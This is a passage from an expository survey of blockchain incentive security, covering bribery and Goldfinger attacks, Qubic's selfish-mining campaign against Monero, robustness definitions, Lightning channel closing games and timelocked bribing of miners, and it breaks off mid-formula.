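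A low griefing factor isn't enough if the attacker gains when victims leave. Let the reward per validator be proportional to N⁻ᵖ, where N is the number of validators. Rewards don't depend on N when p is 0, but when p is 1, validators share a fixed total reward, so each departure raises the income of those who stay. If the number of validators rises and falls in proportion to pay, departures after a small attack raise the income of everyone who stays, including the attacker, by p/(1 + p) times what each victim lost.

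If the attacker has half the validators and the griefing factor is 3, each of the attacker's validators loses 1 coin for every 3 that each victim loses. With a fixed pot, everyone recovers 1.5 coins, so the attacker gains half a coin per validator. If p is one half, everyone recovers 1 coin and the attacker breaks even. Ethereum uses this second rule for newly created coins, but transaction fees behave like a fixed pot, so the protection against profitable attacks weakens as fees make up more of validators' income.

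Limiting how fast validators can leave also helps, because the attacker must then pay for longer. Buterin further suggests letting newcomers join on condition that enough others join with them. He concedes that none of these defences is perfect.

### Bribes that cost nothing when they work

An adversary without validators or computing power can pay coin maximisers to do the damage. The computer scientist Andrew Miller devised the cheapest known method, the P + epsilon attack, and Buterin (2015) analyzed it in *The P + epsilon Attack*.

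Suppose 100 people vote on whether a parcel arrived, and each earns 10 coins for voting with the majority. The parcel did not arrive. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, because a voter who expects the others to tell the truth earns the 10 coins only by doing the same. A briber who wants the opposite verdict promises 11 coins to everyone who votes "arrived", but pays only if "arrived" loses. The table shows what Ann, one of the voters, receives.

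| | Ann votes "not arrived" | Ann votes "arrived" |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote "not arrived"** | 10 | 11 (from the briber) |
| **Most others vote "arrived"** | 0 | 10 |

Voting "arrived" is now a dominant strategy. If everyone follows it, "arrived" wins and the briber pays nothing. The briber needs only enough money to make the promise believable. If "arrived" loses, at most 49 people voted for it, so locking 539 coins in a contract is enough, and the briber gets them back if "arrived" wins. The vote already had an equilibrium in which everyone lies, and the promise removes the one in which everyone tells the truth.

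If 60 of the 100 voters always comply, telling the truth despite the bribe, "not arrived" wins and the briber owes 11 coins to each of the other 40. Buterin suggests that Bitcoin may have similar protection, because attackers can't be certain that everyone will do what pays most.

Deposits also make the attack harder. If voters on the losing side of a close vote forfeit 1,000 coins, the briber has to promise more than 1,010 coins per voter and be able to show nearly 50,000 coins. The briber still pays nothing if the attack succeeds. Voters might instead try to collect the bribe without changing the verdict, by having 51 vote truthfully and 49 lie. But each of the 51 would earn more by lying, so the plan fails.

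The same attack works on miners. When Buterin wrote, a block paid 25 bitcoins. An attacker trying to reverse payments could promise 25.01 bitcoins to any miner whose block on the attacker's branch ended up worthless. Extending that branch would then be every miner's best choice, and if they all did, the attacker would owe nothing. Bitcoin miners have no deposits to lose, so the attacker needs funds only in proportion to the block rewards at stake.

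In other methods, the attacker pays up front. *Incentivizing Double-Spend Collusion in Bitcoin*, by Liao and Katz, describes the "whale attack", in which an attacker with a minority of the mining power attracts miners to a rival branch with unusually large fees. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, presents smart contracts for bribing validators, so that neither side has to trust the other. The post leaves the game theory of these contracts as an open question.

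### What deposits can do against bribery

*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) analyzes bribes paid to validators for signing conflicting blocks. The bribes are in dollars, and the coin's price falls if enough validators take part. The attack succeeds only if validators holding a share α of the locked coins, typically one third, take part, and no validator holds that much alone.

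If the briber pays for the act itself, the prescribed behaviour is not an equilibrium without slashing, because a lone validator who accepts can't make the attack succeed, so the token's price holds and the bribe is profit. If the briber pays only after a successful attack, the prescribed behaviour is an equilibrium, because a lone validator who accepts gets nothing. In both cases, everyone accepting is an equilibrium, provided no validator is large enough to stop the attack alone.

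With slashing, the prescribed behaviour is an equilibrium exactly when no validator's bribe exceeds the value of their deposit by more than a negligible amount. However, there can still be a second equilibrium in which validators accept the bribes and attack. Suppose each validator has locked 100 coins worth $10 each, a successful attack would push the price down to $1, and the briber offers everyone $200. A validator who expects the attack to succeed gains by accepting, because the deposit they lose would then be worth only $100.

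- If Ann expects the others to refuse, accepting costs her a deposit worth $1,000, so she refuses.
- If she expects them all to accept, the price will fall whatever she does. Refusing saves a deposit worth only $100, so she takes the $200.

The more the attack lowers the price, the smaller the bribe needed to sustain this second equilibrium. If the price falls to zero, slashing has no effect.

Karakostas and colleagues also show that if the total budget for bribes is below α times the value of all deposits, there is an equilibrium in which too few validators accept for the attack to succeed. At January 2024 prices, that bound was $21.5 billion for Ethereum and about $30 million for Polkadot, a smaller blockchain. A cheaper attack could still succeed, because an equilibrium in which enough validators accept may also exist. The bound also covers only offences that leave proof, such as double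 signing. A validator who takes a bribe to ignore somebody's transactions leaves no proof, so the protocol can't slash their deposit.

### Betting on a coin's fall

Kroll and colleagues coined the name "Goldfinger attack", after the James Bond villain, for an attack on a currency by someone who benefits from its destruction. They list three possible motives: a government may want to stop illegal trade, protesters may want to make a point, and an investor may have bet on a lower price.

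Such an investor borrows coins, sells them, and later buys them back for less. This is called a short position, and it gives the investor a positive w without any malice. Someone who is short 1 per cent of all coins earns a cent for every dollar that holders lose when the price falls. For a currency worth $1 billion, an attack that cuts the price by 20 per cent costs holders $200 million and earns this short seller $2 million, so the attack is profitable if it costs less than $2 million. In 2013, Kroll and colleagues thought nobody could build a short position in bitcoin large enough to justify an attack. Large futures markets have since weakened that argument.

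Their model has two players. Auric would gain A from destroying the currency, and Bond, who represents its users, would lose B. Bond first decides how much to pay miners, and Auric must then outspend the miners to succeed. If A is less than B, Bond pays A and the currency survives, so users pay a kind of tax equal to Auric's potential gain even if he never attacks. If A is greater than B, the currency is destroyed.

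Bond's position is worse if he has to guess A. Suppose B is 100 and A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. Paying 80 would make the currency safe but leave Bond only 20. He does better on average by paying 50, which saves the currency 62.5 per cent of the time and leaves him 50 when it does. Kroll and colleagues add that Auric might destroy confidence, and with it the currency, by making a convincing threat that he never has to carry out.

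Budish reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary thieves in *Trust at Scale* (2024). Competition pushes miners' spending up to roughly what they earn, which he puts at about $36 million a day in recent years. An attacker has to match that spending for as long as the attack lasts, so a one-day attack costs about $36 million, less any block rewards the attacker collects. To be safe from a one-day attack worth $1 billion, Bitcoin would have to pay its miners about 28 times as much every day.

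An attack would cost far more if the attackers' equipment also lost its value. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that would be nearly worthless if the currency collapsed, and Budish estimates that counting this loss makes an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive. This may explain why nobody has attacked Bitcoin in this way. But the loss protects the currency only if a successful attack would make it collapse, and a short seller wants a collapse. Under certain conditions, proof-of-stake protocols can avoid relying on a collapse by confiscating only the attacker's deposit. Budish and his co-authors proved this impossible for protocols like Bitcoin's.

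*Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020), a reply to Budish, considers victims who fight back. A merchant whose payment an attacker has reversed can also rent computing power and restore the original branch. The threat of the resulting war of attrition can deter thieves. It is less likely to deter short sellers, because a public fight over which payments count would probably also lower the coin's price.

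### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Qubic is a blockchain project that directs its miners' machines to outside tasks. Its mining pool attacked Monero in August 2025. Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero and a demonstration of selfish mining. It said it sold the monero it mined to pay its miners bonuses and to buy back and destroy its own coin, QUBIC.

To protect privacy, Monero's blocks don't reveal who mined them. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks by combining records from computers on the Monero network, data that volunteers had intercepted from Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic published after each week. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, an average of 23.4 per cent. Qubic's share approached or passed 50 per cent in a few individual hours, but never reached 51 per cent over a whole day.

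The campaign also lost money compared with honest mining. In the ten periods when Qubic was most clearly withholding blocks, it found 28.3 per cent of all blocks but only 25.8 per cent of those that stayed in the chain. When one of its blocks tied with a competing block, almost no other miners built on Qubic's, and selfish mining isn't profitable for a miner of that size without their help. The wasted blocks later made Monero's puzzle easier, which offset part of the loss. Over these periods and the gaps that followed, Qubic still earned 460 fewer blocks (4 per cent) than it would have by mining honestly. At 0.6 monero per block and a price near $290, that is roughly $80,000.

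Over the whole period, the network discarded 1,227 of Qubic's blocks and 1,780 of other miners' blocks. This suggests a griefing factor of about 1.5, but the estimate is rough because some blocks are lost by chance and the puzzle later became easier, which helped all miners.

Qubic's opponents also went beyond what the protocol requires. Volunteers reconstructed secret blocks from Qubic's internal traffic and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and then leaving the transactions out of the block data it sent to its miners, so that outsiders couldn't complete the blocks. Lee and Kim can't establish whether the volunteers affected Qubic's rewards.

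A coin maximiser who understood these numbers would have mined honestly, so Qubic's payoff probably included something besides coins. Lee and Kim consider a Goldfinger motive and the value of publicity, but the prices don't settle the question. Between 1 August and 17 October, monero fell by about 20 per cent at one point but ended 1 per cent down. Shorting $400,000 of monero at the start and closing at the lowest price would have earned about as much as Qubic lost in rewards. Lee and Kim report no such bet, and the fall may have had other causes. QUBIC traded about a quarter above its starting price at one point but ended 43 per cent down, so the campaign did not bring its holders a lasting gain.

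## Robustness: protection when some participants behave unexpectedly

An incentive-compatible protocol makes deviating unprofitable, but it doesn't limit the harm this does to others. That matters because participants sometimes deviate at a loss, as Qubic did.

Abraham and colleagues illustrate the gap with a bargaining game. If everyone stays, each participant gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays after somebody else has left gets 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no coalition can improve on it, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. But if one of ten participants goes home, that participant loses 1 and the other nine lose a total of 18.

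This fragility also weakens the incentive to stay. Ann gets 1 for certain by leaving, and gets 2 by staying only if all the others stay, so staying is better only if she thinks the chance that they all stay is above 50 per cent. If each of the other nine leaves independently with a probability above about 7.4 per cent, she does better to leave. With 100 participants, that threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent.

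Large systems always contain some people who don't respond to incentives as the designer expects. On Gnutella, a file-sharing network, sharing files used up bandwidth and carried a risk of lawsuits, and almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing. Yet the top 1 per cent of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. Abraham and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy providing files, while others may want to sabotage the service or simply misuse their software.

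### Resilience, immunity and robustness

An equilibrium σ is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k participants can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Let K be such a coalition, τ_K the strategies it switches to, and σ_−K the strategies of everyone outside it. Then at least one member i of K must have

uᵢ(σ_−K, τ_K) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

The equilibrium is t-immune if deviations by up to t participants never make the others worse off. Whatever strategies τ_T a group T of that size adopts, every participant i outside T must have

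uᵢ(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

Staying at the bargaining table is k-resilient for every k but not 1-immune. A protocol can also be 1-immune but not 2-resilient. In the earlier example, an account pays Ben and Cleo 5 coins each if both sign. A protocol that tells them not to sign is 1-immune, because Ben's signature alone doesn't harm Cleo, but it isn't 2-resilient, because both gain if they both sign.

Robustness combines the two properties and adds a further condition. In the formulation of *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021), an equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and if, for any coalition K and any separate group T of up to t others, at least one member i of K has

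uᵢ(σ_−(K∪T), τ_K, τ_T) ≤ uᵢ(σ_−T, τ_T).

T may behave unexpectedly whether the coalition complies or deviates, so complying must remain the coalition's best choice even when T tries to help it deviate. Suppose a protocol pays each participant 10 coins for complying and nothing otherwise, regardless of what the others do. This protocol is 1-resilient and 1-immune. But if Ben promises 15 coins to anyone who deviates, Ann gains 5 by accepting, so the protocol isn't (1, 1)-robust.

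With k = 1 and t = 0, only the ordinary Nash condition remains. Every game with finitely many strategies has a Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random, but many have no k-resilient equilibrium when k is 2 or more.

Researchers also disagree about when a coalition counts as gaining. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each get 1 by complying, and nothing changes if only one of them deviates. If Ann and Cleo deviate together, Cleo gets −2, while Ann gets 5 in one version of the game and 3 in another.

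| The deviation counts as profitable if | Ann 5, Cleo −2 | Ann 3, Cleo −2 |
|---|---|---|
| every member gains | no | no |
| the members' total rises | yes, from 2 to 3 | no, it falls from 2 to 1 |
| at least one member gains | yes | yes |

Rain and colleagues, who devised both versions, prefer the middle test. A test that requires every member to gain misses the danger when Ann gets 5, since she could pay Cleo to join. The strictest test, which counts any single member's gain, raises a false alarm when Ann gets 3, since she can't afford to compensate Cleo. An earlier paper, by Abraham and colleagues in 2006, uses the strictest test because one member may control the others' computers or be able to threaten them.

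### Closing a channel safely or profitably

Immunity is often too strong a requirement. *Game Theoretical Framework for Analyzing Blockchains Robustness* (Zappalà, Belotti and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the opening of a Lightning channel, which gives Alice and Bob a payoff of 1 each if both sign. If Bob refuses, Alice gets 0, which violates immunity even though she is no worse off than before.

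They therefore propose weak immunity, which requires only that compliant participants never end up below their starting position. With payoffs measured from that position, the condition is uᵢ(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ 0. Tendermint, a protocol in which validators vote on each block, meets this standard for compliant validators as long as fewer than a third of the others deviate. Bitcoin isn't weakly immune, because any miner has some small chance of replacing a block that users already treat as settled.

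The half-burning protocol is immune because nothing the other nine participants do changes what Ann gets by signing. It is also (k, t)-robust for every possible k and t. But it is not weakly immune, because Ann always ends up worse off than she started.

When two parties close a Lightning channel, the safe choice and the equilibrium choice can differ. Zappalà and colleagues model a game in which Alice and Bob each choose once, at the same time, whether to close alone by publishing the latest state, close together by signing a joint transaction, or do nothing. A player's payoff is 1 for getting their coins immediately, 0 for getting them after a wait, and −1 if the coins stay stuck. If both close alone, each is equally likely to publish first and have to wait, so each gets ½ on average. In each payoff pair, Alice's is listed first.

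| | Bob closes alone | Bob closes together | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice closes alone** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Alice closes together** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Alice does nothing** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

The table is symmetric, so six cases cover all nine cells:

- If both close alone, either could raise their payoff from ½ to 1 by choosing to close together. This isn't an equilibrium.
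- If one closes alone and the other chooses to close together, the one closing alone could go from 0 to 1 by agreeing. This isn't an equilibrium.
- If one closes alone and the other does nothing, the first would fall from 0 to −1 by changing, and the second already has 1. This is an equilibrium.
- If both close together, each already has the highest payoff. This is an equilibrium.
- If one chooses to close together and the other does nothing, either could go from −1 to 0 by closing alone. This isn't an equilibrium.
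- If both do nothing, the same change raises −1 to 0. This isn't an equilibrium.

Doing nothing is weakly dominated by choosing to close together, because it is never better and is worse when the other person also wants to close together. Once doing nothing is eliminated, closing together yields 1 whatever the other person does, while closing alone yields ½ or 0, so the only remaining equilibrium is for both to close together.

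But closing together is riskier. If Alice chooses it and Bob does nothing, she gets −1. Closing alone, with a worst payoff of 0, is the only choice that never loses money, yet it is not an equilibrium for both players to close alone.

### The closing game in several steps

This conflict depends heavily on letting Alice act only once. In practice, if Bob ignores her proposal to close together, she can still close alone afterwards. Rain and colleagues model the closing as a sequence of moves, and include attempts to cheat and the fee f for punishing them. Each person's payoff is the coins they receive minus the coins they are owed, plus small adjustments for the benefit of closing and the cost of waiting.

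Working backwards from the last move shows what coin maximisers would do. Suppose Alice is owed 3 coins, Bob is owed 7 and the fee is 1.

1. If Alice publishes an old state, Bob gains 3 − 1 = 2 coins by punishing her. He does so, and she loses her 3.
2. If she proposes an unfair split, Bob ignores it. Her best remaining move is to close alone with the correct state.
3. If she proposes a fair split, Bob can sign, and both get their coins immediately. He can also ignore her, in which case she closes alone and only she has to wait.

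Closing together and closing alone can now both occur in equilibrium, and neither exposes a compliant person to a loss as long as both balances are at least f. However, if Alice and Bob can also renegotiate their balances while closing, coin maximisers would not close alone as their first move.

Rain and colleagues call a prescribed course of play secure if it is weakly immune, resists collusion and survives this backward reasoning. Different complete plans can satisfy different properties, provided the plans agree on what to do when nobody deviates. A cautious participant and a coin maximiser may therefore intend to react differently to a deviation.

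Even in this richer model, a protocol can deter cheating without protecting the victim. Suppose the fee is 2 coins, Alice's current balance is 1.8, and she holds an old state that gives her 3. If she publishes it, Bob loses 1.2 by ignoring her and only 0.2 by punishing her, so he punishes her and she loses everything. A coin maximiser wouldn't try this, but if Alice does it out of spite or by mistake, Bob loses 0.2 coins even though he followed the protocol. Punishing her is worthwhile for Bob only if her balance in the old state is at least the fee, but to protect him from loss, her current balance must also be at least the fee.

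Payments through intermediaries aren't weakly immune in this model. After Alice has locked coins for a payment, the next person on the route can ignore it and tie up her coins until the timelock expires. Zappalà and colleagues reach the opposite result because they give a failed payment a payoff of 0, whereas Rain and colleagues count the wait as a small loss. (Routing also fails the collusion test, because of the wormhole attack.)

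Such proofs are long and easy to get wrong by hand, and older software for solving games needed specific numbers where these models have variables such as f. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) presents CheckMate, a tool that automatically decides whether a modelled protocol is both incentive-compatible and Byzantine fault-tolerant by turning these questions into statements of real arithmetic. Its developers have run it on 15 examples, five based on real protocols. As Avarikioti and colleagues point out, tools of this kind analyze one protocol in isolation. CheckMate also can't detect moves missing from a model, so if the model leaves out the option of publishing an old state, the proof won't cover it.

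### When messages cost something

Robustness helps determine when participants can do without a trustworthy mediator like Myerson's. Abraham and colleagues proved in 2006 that participants can replace the mediator with private messages among themselves if n > 3(k + t), where n is the number of participants, k is the maximum size of a colluding group, and t is the maximum number of participants who behave unexpectedly. With 100 participants, k + t can be as high as 33.

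That theorem assumes that messages are free. If each one costs its sender even a tiny amount, (1, 1)-robustness is out of reach in a simple game, however many participants there are. The system is the network from the earlier example in which silence is an equilibrium, and it keeps working if one participant fails. Abraham and colleagues argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose there were a (1, 1)-robust equilibrium in which the system works at least sometimes. Somebody must then send a first message. Say that Ann sends it to Ben.
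2. Suppose Ben is the one strange participant, and he never communicates with anybody.
3. Ann's message to him then changes nothing. If she doesn't send it, the outcome is the same and she saves the cost.
4. So complying isn't Ann's best choice when Ben behaves this way. But robustness requires it to be her best choice however Ben behaves, so the supposed equilibrium can't exist.

The argument applies to every equilibrium except the silent one. The proof relies on the strict definition of robustness, which requires that Ann would have no regrets even if she found out that Ben is silent.

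Weaker definitions drop this requirement. One option is to give Ann beliefs about who might behave unexpectedly and how. Suppose a working system is worth 10 coins to her, sending Ben a message costs 0.01, and not sending it raises the risk of failure by one percentage point if he is behaving normally. Sending the message is then worth 0.1 coins if Ben is behaving normally and nothing if he is silent, so she should send it unless she is more than 90 per cent sure that he is silent.

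Ann could instead choose the strategy with the best worst case. Skipping a message may then be a bad idea, because it could bring the system down if somebody else also fails. Researchers used this approach to design a cooperative backup system that tolerates arbitrary behaviour by fewer than a third of its computers.

A designer can also tolerate small gains from deviating. One live-streaming system guarantees that nobody can gain more than 10 per cent by deviating, which left its designers free to let people join and leave and to limit how much each has to upload. Another option is to prepare for particular kinds of odd behaviour, such as hoarding tokens in a system where people earn them by helping one another. But real participants may behave differently from the model, and a strategy tuned to the model may then be far from the best.

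### Consensus among Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants

The backup system's designers introduced a model, usually called BAR, that includes Byzantine participants, altruistic ones, who always comply, and rational ones, who maximise their payoff. Abraham and colleagues think "obedient" is a better word than "altruistic", because these participants follow the protocol whether or not it helps anyone.

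In the model that *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) applies to Ethereum-style validators, a briber holds a share α of the locked coins, and validators who accept any sufficient bribe hold a fraction β of the rest. The briber can therefore control up to α + (1 − α)β of the locked coins. A briber with 10 per cent of the coins can reach one third, enough to stop a chain like Ethereum from finalising blocks, if bribable validators hold 26 per cent of the rest.

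*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) makes the worst-case approach precise for this model. Each rational participant chooses the strategy that does best against the most damaging Byzantine behaviour, assuming the other rational participants keep to their equilibrium strategies. The paper applies this approach to the verifier's dilemma among validators who are supposed to check blocks before voting. Fines for approving bad blocks make honest checking an equilibrium that survives small changes in the number of Byzantine and rational validators. If the protocol also plants deliberate errors, the equilibrium survives any numbers of these validators below certain limits.

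Rational validators could instead punish one another for skipping the checks, for example by temporarily halting the chain. Reynouard and colleagues point out that Byzantine validators could then trigger these punishments at will by posing as lazy rational ones.

A protocol designed to tolerate crashes can fail because of a single rational participant. Five validators that must be able to continue after two of them crash can't wait for more than three votes. If slow connections divide four of them into two pairs, the fifth can vote for a different block with each pair, so that both blocks get three votes. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) proves that when delays are unpredictable, no protocol with n participants can resist t crashes and k rational participants who profit from such a split if k + 2t ≥ n, unless it pays members of a coalition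 to betray it, which is called "baiting".

Their later protocol, TRAP, uses baiting to tolerate more colluders than the classical limit of one third. In *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*, Srivastava and Gujar (2024) found a second, dangerous equilibrium when validators use such a protocol for block after block. Suppose an attack earns each rational member of a coalition 10 coins a round, and each member values the next round's coins at nine tenths of this round's. If the coalition can keep attacking indefinitely, staying loyal is worth 100 coins, more than the 30 coins a member would get for betraying the coalition and ending it.

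Srivastava and Gujar's own protocol, pRFT, doesn't depend on betrayal. Its validators exchange signatures before finalising a block, so always-comply validators can identify anyone who signed two versions and take their deposit. This makes complying a dominant strategy for validators who profit only from double-spending. Srivastava and Gujar also prove that when rational validators profit from stalling or censorship, no protocol works once Byzantine and rational validators together reach a third of all validators, because a validator who stays silent on purpose looks just like one that has crashed.

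Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, return to baiting and take the size of the deposit into account. Attackers who spend the same coins on ζ separate branches gain ζ − 1 times their spendable coins, but must keep the compliant validators on each branch from hearing about the other branches. Naderi and Gramoli show that the chance of success falls exponentially with ζ. If, for example, two branches succeed one time in five and three branches one time in 25, and failure costs the deposit, then a deposit of a quarter of the spendable coins is enough against the first attack and about 8 per cent against the second. The protocol also encrypts reports of fraud at first, so that a coalition can't tell who has betrayed it until it is too late. The calculation assumes that compliant validators are spread evenly across the network.

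In *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026) don't assume that any validators always follow the protocol. They assume instead that at least one full node, a computer that stores the validators' signed decisions but doesn't vote, is honest and always online. Nobody needs to know which one it is. Users forward each decision they receive to the full nodes, wait, and accept it only if no conflicting decision comes back. Two honest users then never accept conflicting histories, whatever the validators do.

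For 100 validators, the limits are:

| Protocol | Byzantine validators, at most | Always-comply validators, at least | Main additional assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical consensus | 33 | 67 | none about payoffs |
| TRAP | 33 | 51 | colluders betray one another for a reward |
| pRFT | 24 | 51 | colluders profit only from double-spending |
| STAKE | 33 | 34 | deposits are large enough compared with spendable coins |
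| Honest full node | 33 | 0 | messages arrive within a known time |

The safety of the protocol in the last row comes with weaker protection against censorship and stalling. An attacker who supplies 33 of the 67 signatures on each block earns 49 per cent of the block's fees, and can use that income for bribes that keep out transactions carrying up to almost 49 per cent of the available fees. Keeping out more costs the attacker one coin for each additional coin of fees.

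Conflicting decisions also permanently stop users from accepting further blocks. Any two sets of 67 signatures out of 100 share at least 34 signers, so an attacker with 33 Byzantine validators needs to bribe only one more to sign both decisions. The proof therefore rules out such a freeze only if the attacker's budget is less than about one validator's deposit.

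## What happens when protocols run together

Lightning's penalty protects Bob only if his transaction reaches a block before Alice's timelock runs out. A proof about the channel alone assumes that it will. On a live chain, miners choose what goes into a block, and Alice can pay them to leave Bob's transaction out, so Bob can lose his coins even if the proof is correct.

### From a transaction to a payoff

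Avarikioti and colleagues divide the system into layers and treat each one as a game whose result feeds the next.

1. In the application layer, the people using a protocol make their choices. The result is a set of transactions, each with a fee and a time at which its sender announces it.
2. In the network layer, the transactions spread to miners. A user may send one to some miners and not to others.
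3. In the consensus layer, miners decide which transactions to include and in what order.
4. The ordering fixes everyone's balance, and so their payoffs.

The analyst works backwards, first finding how miners would respond to every possible set of transactions. The analyst can then model the blockchain as something that turns transactions into orderings with known probabilities, and use that model to study the application. Analysing the application on another chain requires replacing only the model of the blockchain. Many earlier analyses cover one layer and take the behaviour of the others as given. Others treat an application and its miners as a single game, and must be redone for every new combination.

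Most of the examples below use the model mentioned earlier, in which miners can leave out transactions but cannot fork the chain or withhold blocks. Fees are their only income.

### Paying miners to ignore a claim

Suppose Alice locks 1 coin for Bob in a hashed timelock contract. Bob can claim the coin by publishing a secret whose hash is written into the contract. If the coin is still there after T blocks, Alice can take it back. In a payment channel, Bob usually shows Alice the secret directly, and they agree on new balances without putting anything on the blockchain. They need the contract only if one of them stops cooperating.

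*Timelocked Bribing* (Khabbazian, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2020) describes how Alice can attack the contract. When Bob publishes his claim, she announces a refund transaction with a much larger fee, up to nearly the whole coin. Miners can't include the refund before block T, and Bob's claim would make it invalid, so any miner who wants her fee must keep his claim out of the chain until then. A failed attempt costs Alice nothing, because an invalid transaction pays no fee.

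A tiny miner will almost certainly not find the block that pays the bribe, so it takes Bob's fee at once. Avarikioti and colleagues call such miners myopic. Suppose myopic miners together hold 2 per cent of the computing power, two large miners hold 49 per cent each, and T is 144 blocks, about a day. Bob offers a fee f for his claim, and Alice offers F for her refund. One of the large miners finds the first block after Bob's claim.

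1. Including the claim earns the miner f for certain.
2. If the miner leaves it out, the claim must also stay out of the next 143 blocks. A large miner finds each of these with probability 0.98, so the chance that no myopic miner finds any of them is 0.98¹⁴³, about 5.6 per cent.
3. The miner must then also find the block in which the refund becomes valid, which has probability 0.49.

Leaving the claim out therefore pays only if

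0.49 · 0.98¹⁴³ · F > f,

which means that F must be more than 36.7 times f. Avarikioti and colleagues round this to 36. Below the threshold, whoever finds the first block includes Bob's claim. They use two equal miners because this appears to be the worst case for Bob when nobody has a majority. A miner with 10 per cent of the power would want a bribe about five times as large. Their argument for the worst case is informal, and they plan to make it rigorous.

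In a channel with 1 coin, Alice can't offer more than the coin she would get back. Bob is safe if he is willing to pay 1/36 of a coin, about 0.028, to get his claim through. He normally won't have to pay it, because Alice knows cheating would fail and agrees to update the channel. But if he would pay at most 0.01 and Alice offers 0.5, both large miners ignore his claim. It then stays out of all 144 blocks about 5.5 per cent of the time, in which case Alice keeps half a coin that belongs to Bob.

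The share of myopic miners matters enormously:

| Power held by myopic miners | Smallest bribe that works, as a multiple of Bob's fee | Fee that protects 1 coin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.5% | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| None | 2 | 0.5 |

The 2 per cent is a crude estimate. It is the share of recent blocks that a Bitcoin statistics site lists under "Other". Using the site's "Unknown" category instead gives 0.5 per cent.

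If no miners are myopic, the length of the timelock doesn't change the bribe needed. *MAD-HTLC* (2020) proves this for a fixed set of patient miners, where the bribe depends on the smallest miner's share of the power. If that share is 1 per cent, the bribe has to be about 100 times Bob's fee, whether the timelock lasts an hour or a month. But with 2 per cent myopic miners, doubling the timelock to 288 blocks raises the threshold in the two-miner case from 37 to about 670. An unclaimed coin then stays locked for two days.

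Bob also loses protection as the deadline approaches. With 72 blocks left the threshold is 8.6 times his fee, and with 10 left it is about 2.5 times. Near the end, Alice does better to close the channel and bribe, so Bob has to settle earlier. A rule that lets him reveal the secret any time before the deadline is therefore not incentive-compatible for coin maximisers.

These figures assume that the whole bribe goes to the miner who confirms the refund, which used to be the only method on Bitcoin. A smart contract can instead pay every miner who leaves the claim out. In the example in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025), miners register with the contract and collect once the refund has gone through. The attacker pays five bribes and two transaction fees and keeps the rest of the locked coins. Avarikioti and colleagues' bounds show that a total bribe below about 18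 times Bob's fee fails, however it is divided, when T is 144 and 2 per cent of the mining power is myopic.

Threats are harder to rule out. A large miner could announce that it won't build on any block containing Bob's claim, so small miners would risk losing their whole block by including it. If the threat deterred all of them, the threshold would fall from 36.7 to 2. The model excludes such threats by assumption, but *Bribe & Fork* (2024) studies how the threat of a fork makes bribery cheaper.

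*Securing Lightning Channels against Rational Miners*, by Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues, says that nobody in the Bitcoin community has reported a real attack of this kind. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the blockchain doesn't record the transactions that miners left out.

### Known and unknown block producers

Bitcoin miners don't know who will find the next block. Ethereum publishes its schedule of block producers in advance, while validators on Algorand and Cardano know only their own turns. A public schedule helps someone who wants to bribe block producers, because those who take a bribe don't have to gamble on what the others will do.

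Suppose three patient validators hold 10, 30 and 40 per cent of the locked coins, myopic ones hold 20 per cent, and the timelock lasts eight blocks. Alice has 4.5 times Bob's fee to spend. If the schedule is public and gives none of the eight blocks to a myopic validator, she needs to pay each patient validator slightly more than Bob's fee. One payment is enough even for a validator with several blocks, since it could have collected Bob's fee only once. The remaining money pays whoever produces the block in which the refund becomes valid. All the validators can see that the plan will work, so they go along with it. The probability of such a schedule is 0.8⁸, about 17 per cent.

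If nobody knows the schedule, the same budget is too small for the bribe to work. The first validator's chance of being paid is at most 0.8⁷, so even if the whole budget went to that validator, the bribe would be worth at most 0.94 times Bob's fee on average.

Using Bitcoin's actual distribution of computing power and a myopic share of 2 per cent, Avarikioti and colleagues find that an unpredictable schedule is at least as good for Bob as a public one, whatever the bribe, once the timelock reaches 139 blocks. Lightning's usual 144 is just above that. The chain with the public schedule is idealised, because the theorem needs a schedule that covers the whole timelock and Ethereum's epochs last only 6.4 minutes. A small validator who can see its own turn coming also has no particular reason to be myopic, so the model may overstate how well chains with public schedules resist bribery. The case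 where validators know only their own turns remains open.

### Collateral for the miner

Alice can use the same attack against a channel's penalty. She publishes a revoked state and bribes miners to leave out Bob's penalty transaction until her timelock expires.

Aumayr and colleagues show that a coin maximiser wouldn't try this if Bob constantly watches for pending transactions. Alice and Bob would outbid each other until both offered miners the channel's entire capacity. Miners would then take Bob's offer, because it pays immediately, and Alice would lose the small reserve she could have kept by complying. But if Alice wants to hurt Bob, she can start this bidding war on purpose. She loses her reserve, and Bob loses all his coins to a miner.

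In their alternative, called CRAB, each party locks extra collateral c on top of the channel's usable capacity v. If Alice publishes a revoked state, Bob's penalty transaction reveals a secret that lets a miner take her collateral. Alice can offer a bribe of at most v, and a miner with less than half of the power expects less than v/2 from waiting for it. Collateral of

c > v/2

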